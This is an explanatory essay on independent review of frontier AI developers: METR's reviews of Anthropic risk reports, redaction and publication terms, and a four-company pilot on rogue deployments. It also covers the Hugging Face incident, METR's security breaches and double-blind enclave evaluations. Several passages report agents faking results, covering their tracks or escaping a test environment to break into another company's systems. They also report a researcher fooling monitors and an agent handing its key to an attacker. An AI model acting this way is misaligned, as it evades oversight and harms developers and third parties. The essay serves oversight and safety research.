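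The May 2026 review shows how private evidence can expose a false statement in a public document. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five again, then wrote in its report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

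METR also objected that the survey's lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger threshold in or out. METR considered this a minor issue, but thought it might have nudged people towards answers that ruled the danger out.

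METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and months of public use had produced no credible claims that it could. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved part of their method in the October 2026 misalignment review, but they did not change any of their conclusions. Zvi sums up their verdict in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

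The November review covered two versions of the same claim. In the public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

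The public sentence was more reassuring than the private text, though not plainly false. An auditor that sees only the redacted passages can miss this kind of difference, because the problem is in the text the company wrote to replace them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

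### Who approves what the auditor publishes

A reviewer who has read confidential material can reveal it by accident, so the developer usually checks the review before publication. The pilot's non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to do this, but Anthropic changed nothing. METR considered the check reasonable, on an informal understanding that it was meant to prevent leaks and did not give Anthropic approval over conclusions about risk.

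In the two reviews that followed, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions, and could say publicly at any point that it was reviewing the report. This weakened the veto, because people would have noticed if an announced review never appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto. It required only one change, in the Opus 4.6 review, where METR rephrased a minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the developer to redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October 2026, though Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted their review.

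The terms for November let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic used its right to redact heavily in a companion study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

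McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that explaining the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster and increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is stronger here than for most commercial redactions, because releasing the redacted information could itself cause the harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important evidence.

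OpenAI has also kept the right to approve what outside testers publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. OpenAI has since described such approval as a check for confidential information and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can remove mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute findings it dislikes. A safer rule would let the developer remove secrets and suggest corrections, but let the auditor decide which corrections to accept.

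### Testing a case that someone else built

In all five reviews, METR looked for faults in an argument that Anthropic had already made. Anthropic had chosen which dangers to address and what evidence to present. This kind of review takes much less work than a fresh investigation, and it forces the developer to commit to an argument that can be shown to be wrong. But a reviewer who finds every step sound may still miss a danger that the developer never considered.

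A good reviewer can partly overcome this. In the May 2026 review, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research. Progress could speed up dramatically if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, assuming that dangerous automation would appear in that field first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate the assumption deeply.

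The form also depends on the developer's good faith. The pilot's follow-up questions helped correct an honest mistake about training, but they would be less effective against a company determined to mislead its reviewer. For example, METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the survey participants, so it could not tell exactly what anyone had said.

METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. No document could supply this evidence, and an auditor cannot have it before release or for a model that only the company's own staff use. The same review would therefore have provided less assurance before the decision to deploy, when a developer most needs it.

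An assessor can avoid some of these limits by doing its own analysis. In the companion study to the November review, for example, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

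The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main result as growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR could show how much the result depended on these choices because it had done the calculation itself. It relied on Anthropic for the internal data but made its own argument. METR had also produced its own assessment earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies.

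Developers can also ask for criticism of a method before they have a finished case. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, along with what OpenAI did in response. Advice at this stage can still improve an experiment, but an assessor that helped design a test is less independent when it later judges the results.

### What different levels of access let an auditor conclude

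"Reviewed" could mean that an auditor read one document or spent eleven weeks inside a company. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales that would make the difference clear.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with evaluators who test models. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time available, and they define three access levels. They argue that wider access reduces false negatives, where a test misses a danger that is really there. This has a direct effect on what an evaluator can conclude:

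| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude if it finds no dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, meaning only the model's inputs and outputs, with minimal information | Its own tests did not bring out the ability, which may still exist |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, which goes partly beyond inputs and outputs, with substantial information | The ability is less likely, because it can rule out some reasons why a test might miss it |
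| AL3 | White-box access to the model's internal workings, with comprehensive information | The ability is unlikely, though this is still not proof |

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability needs much less access, because one clear demonstration at AL1 is enough to show that the ability exists.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, covers audits of whole companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. At AAL-1, an auditor can say that the claims it examined held up against the evidence it saw during a fixed period, but it still has to trust the company on much of the rest. AAL-2 and AAL-3 provide more confidence and require less trust. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor also say that the company was very unlikely to have deceived it. The paper recommends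 AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

METR's reviews do not include a grade on either scale. The October 2026 misalignment review was based on a single document and would be near the bottom of the assurance scale, if it qualified at all. The November work drew on far more time and evidence, but nothing in its published terms suggests that it could have withstood determined deception. METR accepted in both cases that the risk was low, so a reader who saw only the verdicts would not know that one had much stronger support.

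The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent assessors, takes a simpler approach with its standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Readers can use a minimum standard to reject a weak review, but not to judge how much confidence to place in one that passes.

### What Anthropic's own policy requires

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, external review is more an aim than a general duty. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. Zvi describes the policy as a plan, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

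When Anthropic announced version 3 in February 2026, it said it would appoint outside reviewers in certain circumstances. These reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest and would see the risk report unredacted or minimally redacted. The company also said that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running pilots. METR's early reviews were therefore voluntary.

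Anthropic had changed the policy's rules on redaction and review by the time of its August report. According to Zvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, may now request an external review but had not done so. This lets someone other than the company's managers start one. The trust would also need a say in what the reviewers can see and publish, since otherwise the review could be as limited as one based on a single document.

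## How one assessor works inside several competing companies

An assessor can also collect confidential evidence from several rival developers and publish one account of the risk across all of them. The developers don't have to show each other anything.

Sharing through one assessor takes fewer agreements than direct exchange. Four companies that wanted to compare their unpublished safety evidence directly would need six agreements, one for each pair, and n companies would need n(n − 1)/2. With a shared assessor, four companies need only four. The assessor can also learn things that no single developer could, such as whether a fault comes from one company's training or appears in every company's models. But it then holds the secrets of all four companies, and the public learns only what they let it disclose.

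### The four-company pilot

In early 2026, METR assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies' use of them for their own work. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR wanted to know whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published on 19 May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

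METR describes a process with four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
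4. METR wrote a public report on all four, which no company had the right to approve.

Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. Under the new terms, a company could keep a fact out of the report but could not stop METR from publishing a conclusion it disliked. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report still ran to over 300 pages.

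Pooling the evidence let METR show that agents across the industry had acted against their users' intentions. The report documents 44 such incidents, some of which involved agents faking results or trying to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. A single developer could have dismissed a few such incidents as a quirk of its own models.

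Reading a model's chain of thought is a good way to catch it misbehaving only if the model has to write out its reasoning. METR concluded from private information about the models' architecture that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. METR could publish this conclusion without describing any company's architecture. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, and METR relied on their statements for this.

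The evidence on monitoring was more mixed. A METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, which suggests that a model that must plan in writing would find them much harder to evade. An Anthropic employee had started that exercise separately from the pilot. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitors, but METR did not publish that work until October.

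METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, for example by hiding a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broad and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI as a whole, so METR could repeat it periodically without waiting for a model release.

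### What the terms cost readers

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". It lists several concessions that made it easier for companies to take part but limit what a reader can infer from the report.

Companies could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, so they could share more with METR than they were willing to see published. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It states at the start of the report that the other redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions. But companies did remove several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark each cut. Readers therefore can't assume that an unmarked passage gives all the evidence METR had. They could in Anthropic's 2025 pilot,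 because every redaction was marked.

Anonymity gives limited protection in such a small group. If a report describes a fault at one of four companies without naming the company, each of the other three can rule itself out and has only three candidates left. The public can't rule out any of the four, so it can't hold any of them responsible.

One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for approval. It did make minor edits for accuracy and add some information they supplied. An outsider writing about four companies' internal systems will get some details wrong, so sharing the draft was probably worthwhile. A small drawback is that readers can't see which sentences changed after a company complained, and have to accept METR's word that the edits were minor.

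METR's restraint is harder to assess. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of companies' capabilities or safety, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR says its need for good working relationships affected these decisions.

It is reasonable to leave out claims that one can't defend, but this becomes a bias if favourable claims face a lower standard. Readers can't check whether they did. They also can't assume that a company has no problems just because the report doesn't criticise it, or use the report to decide which company is safest. Avoiding comparisons benefited the companies, since none had to worry that its candour would help a rival's sales team. But a customer or regulator deciding where to direct its attention would want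 such comparisons.

### Why silent exit biases the published sample

A company could also leave the pilot without the public knowing. This right, known as silent exit, lasted until the company approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before that stage, so a company could read METR's findings and then decide whether to stay.

Companies could leave without any public notice, which made it much less risky to join an experiment with no established template. It also means readers don't know whether the four named companies were the only ones to start.

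Suppose that ten companies join a pilot like this and METR's private findings are bad for four of them. If two of those four leave and everyone else stays, the public report covers eight companies, two of which have bad findings. The true share is 40 per cent, but the published share is 25 per cent. More generally, let p be the share of companies with bad findings, b the chance that such a company stays, and g the chance that a company with good findings stays. The expected published share is then roughly:

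pb / (pb + (1 − p)g)

This equals p when b and g are the same, and falls below p whenever bad news makes a company more likely to leave. A company might also leave for a harmless reason, such as having too few staff to answer METR's questions. If such departures are equally common among companies with good and bad findings, they shrink the sample without making it look safer.

The possible bias weakens only one of METR's two main conclusions. If the companies that remained were those with better results, the conclusion that agents there could plausibly start a small rogue deployment still holds, and it may understate the risk across the industry. But the conclusion that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust may be true of the four companies in the report and false of one that left.

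Nothing in the public record shows that any company left. METR's *Featured Research* lists Amazon with the other four companies as past partners in piloting risk assessments, but Amazon does not appear in the report. METR may have worked with Amazon on a separate pilot, so the discrepancy isn't evidence that Amazon silently left this one. But under the terms of the four-company pilot, a reader can't rule that out.

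METR could fix most of this by naming the participants at the start. Its agreements for two reviews of Anthropic earlier in 2026 let it say publicly at any point that a review was under way. A weaker remedy would be to publish how many companies started and how many finished. Some companies would probably object even to that, because there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess who had left.

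### A second exercise, at one company

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. It now lists a second risk assessment exercise, identified only by its dates, August to October. The dates match METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the resulting report covers only Anthropic. If that study is the second exercise, METR went from four companies to one.

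The narrower study went much deeper, and METR even saw years of data on training methods and forecasts for a future model. Adding models that Anthropic had not yet released raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times, so an outsider with only public data would have got a lower figure.

Anthropic still limited what METR could learn. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and that the interviews kept to an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR also received codenames for the unreleased models, different from the ones Anthropic uses internally. Such codenames don't hinder the assessor's work, and they make a leaked note harder to connect with a particular product.

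Anthropic's right to redact was broadly similar to that of the companies in the first pilot, but it had a much greater effect. In the pilot, METR could say that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. In November, Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. This was mainly because the subject was different. METR could explain why agents might escape supervision without revealing how to build a better model, but the causes of faster research are commercial secrets.

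A study of one company also lacks the benefits of pooling data from several. METR had no comparable internal data from OpenAI, Google or Meta in this exercise, so it could not say whether their research had sped up in the same way. Anthropic also could not have a sensitive fact attributed anonymously to "one company".

METR's wider proposal for informing the public about the loss of control over AI has three parts. For alignment, an assessor would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. For control, the assessor would ask whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The third part covers AI speeding up research.

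The pilot relied on model access and on information from the companies. For the alignment work, METR wants assessors to run their own experiments, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

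### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident tested how much a company would show outsiders after something went wrong.

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this. As The Decoder reports, METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. They would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents had deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances, and whether particular training had caused the behaviour. Investigators couldn't answer these last two questions from logs alone, because logs record only what happened.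 They would need to run the models themselves and examine the training data.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR published their findings on 26 August and called the investigation "brief" in the title.

The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

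A short visit can limit an investigation as much as a redaction can. Even if OpenAI withheld nothing, the three investigators could miss a record because they had no time to find it, and readers of the published report could not tell what was missing. The repeat visits helped, but OpenAI decided whether to offer them. Mother Jones describes this access but doesn't say whether OpenAI could remove anything from the report. Even full freedom to publish would have been less useful than usual, because the investigators had so little time to gather material.

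### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period and can trace a problem in a model's behaviour back to the decisions that caused it.

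A broader but weaker promise followed on 29 September, when Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could satisfy that wording while giving the evaluator much less access than an employee has.

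Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Unlike Accenture, METR does not take payment for its assessments.

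In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. The company can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may describe the nature of any redaction and say whether it agrees.

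Of the publication terms METR has described, these are the best it has had from a developer. They apply only to evaluators in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. Those in the middle tier may also publish without approval but see less, while those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission. The November study of Anthropic's research doesn't show how the new terms work in practice, because it began before the embedding and was done under the older, broader right to redact.

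OpenAI's promise ran into trouble sooner. In October it fired three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, an embedded evaluator will learn little from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

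On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The most detailed public terms are those for Apollo Research, which will place six people inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

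The third claim depends heavily on the last. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use might mean only that nobody had noticed an attempt.

Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

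Apollo will publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact the evidence behind them. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule on staff information keeps rumours out of the report, but it could keep out an employee's warning about a practice that nobody wrote down.

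The other three agreements are narrower. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. The two have not yet settled the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

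| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | Best internal models and non-public information | Could redact its own facts or leave silently, with no right to approve the report |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Can request redactions in narrow categories |
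| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, with staff chosen by OpenAI | Can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and staff for six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and none will check whether the company follows its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls the projects a first phase and plans further assessments, including a longer one by Transluce in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions.

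METR now has agreements with two direct competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, on very different terms. It has broad access at Anthropic and few limits on what it can publish, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. These terms alone will probably lead METR to find and report more faults at Anthropic, and readers who only count the faults could conclude that Anthropic is the more dangerous company.

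## How assessors keep confidential material from leaking

METR holds confidential information from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one leak could reveal either company's secrets to the other. An assessor can set rules for the people who read such material, or have a machine run a test so that neither side has to show its secrets to the other. Contracts support both methods by penalizing leaks, but they can't stop an employee from accidentally revealing something at a conference.

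### METR's rules for its own staff

METR has described its confidentiality system as it stood on 17 February 2026. The rules mainly address leaks in conversation and through METR's computer systems. They also reduce how much each employee knows, which limits the harm a dishonest employee could do.

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The levels cover unreleased models, METR's policy work and funding, and its relationships with developers. METR puts the level at the front of names in Slack, documents and other tools, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for that purpose.

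The most restricted information includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. Only the researchers directly involved know these things, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". That way, nobody has to decide in the middle of a conversation whether someone else might be listening.

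Each evaluation is also isolated from the others. Only the researchers working on it can generate or read the model's outputs, and they use a secret copy of METR's test software. An intruder who got into one project should therefore learn little about the others. But a researcher who notices something odd in one company's model can't freely ask colleagues whether they have seen it in another's.

New staff have one-to-one training in which they practise responding to sensitive questions in realistic, live mock questioning. They need this because even a truthful "no" can leak information. If a METR employee says "no" when METR has no access to a model but "I can't discuss that" when it does, anyone who notices the pattern will understand the second answer as "yes". The employee therefore has to give the same answer in both cases.

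METR also warns staff about calendar entries shown on meeting-room screens, poorly soundproofed rooms, and public prediction-market forecasts on subjects they may have inside knowledge of. Someone who knows where a forecaster works could treat the forecast as a hint about an unreleased model.

Staff can comment on developers using only public information, and have to make clear that they are doing so. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But outside official communications, they should not say that no lab has a model close to doing a particular task, because listeners would assume they had seen the unreleased models. As a result, some of the people best placed to correct false claims about AI can do so only with published evidence.

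METR backs these rules with technical controls. Staff log in with a method designed to resist phishing, and most services accept only approved devices. METR monitors logs from most of its platforms, and alerts unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior or to a wider group. The controls helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time but does not test whether they work over the following months.

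### A stolen key and an exposed database

Attackers tested some of them soon afterwards. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents from March and May. It used a simplified scheme of four data categories to explain what the attackers could have reached:

| Category | Examples | March incident | May incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts on METR's website | Already public | Already public |
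| Generic model access | Unpublished results for public models, and keys to those models | Attackers stole one key | Some data exposed, with no sign that attackers read it |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models without their usual safeguards | No sign of access | Some outputs exposed by mistake, with no sign that attackers read them |
| Highly sensitive | Model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | No sign of access | No sign of access |

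In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately put it on the public internet, behind a Google login. But a fault in the application, which the researcher had built with AI-generated code, silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days. METR suspects the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI.

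The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that let it use a developer's models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes this figure as the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss, because the developer had given them to METR for free.

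METR took so long to notice partly because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. It also received no bill because its credits were free, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

The separation of access worked in this case. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. METR's monitoring failed, and so did its control over where staff kept credentials, because its protections for company computers did not cover a personal server. METR has since tightened its rules on credentials, begun security reviews of applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it can. Its security consultant, Calif, validated METR's findings and independently assessed what the attacker had compromised.

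The May incident came closer to exposing a developer's secrets. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff.

At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. The tool was supposed to return only public data, but a bug let users reach unpublished evaluation results. METR had meant to keep only non-sensitive results in that database, but some sensitive model data had got in. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward.

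The hackers had already probed the same tool in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or read any non-public data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, identify the right records and download them without causing any error messages. METR took the tool down early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, but the hackers did not try it again.

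METR's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is mostly METR's own. METR says it investigated with its consultants, but it describes no separate assessment for May like the one Calif made in March. It also expanded its logging of database queries afterwards, so its earlier records may have been incomplete.

Two safeguards failed in May. The query tool did not restrict users to public data, and the database had already stopped separating sensitive results from ordinary ones. The sensitive data probably stayed secret because the hackers missed the bug and an honest researcher found it. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should not expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security.

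METR showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. It did not name the companies whose data was in the database.

### How a test can run without either side showing its secrets

Neither an assessor nor a developer can leak material it never receives. Assessors have their own secrets to protect, such as test questions. If an evaluator tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives every question in readable form. The questions could then get into training data, even by accident, and spoil the test for later models.

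An evaluator could keep its test from the developer by running the model on its own computers, but developers guard their model weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a test.

A secure enclave is an isolated, hardware-protected computing environment where the two sides can combine their secrets on one machine. It can run an agreed program without showing either side's inputs to the other. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who inspects the memory from outside should see only scrambled data.

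Even if the questions are encrypted, the program that receives them could be written to decrypt them and send them to the developer. The evaluator therefore needs attestation, a signed proof of which program is running.

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of software that change if the software does. As the enclave starts, each layer of software records a hash of the next. The chip signs a report of these hashes with a private key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the program it expects. Ideally, it can work out the expected hashes by building the program from public source code. It also gives the enclave a new random number to include in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.

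An enclave is designed to protect a customer from the company whose computers it rents. A double-blind evaluation, which hides the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, announces who has more and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the attestation, then enters a balance.

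This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer may not want to show an evaluator all the code that runs its model, because the code contains trade secrets. Even secret code consists largely of simple, public operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. The developer can hide how it combines these operations, as long as software confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list. None of the operations on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can safely approve code it can't read. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

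The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
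5. Each uploads its real material through an encrypted connection, along with its code, which may have parts hidden.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with proof that any hidden parts use only approved operations, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted the code.

### The Gemini pilot and its limits

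On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old one. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested it with unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

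OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the non-profit's PySyft software managed the submission, approval and running of each side's code in the pilot. OpenMined had tried a similar system in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic supplied an open-source model, GPT-2, as a stand-in for its own in that trial, and that the test used only five rows of a biology dataset. Neither side therefore risked exposing real secrets.

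In the 2026 pilot, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers to its questions, according to MINT Research. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe the model was. The enclave kept the questions and answers from Google, but AVERI's staff still had to read them, and the enclave could not stop a careless employee from leaking them.

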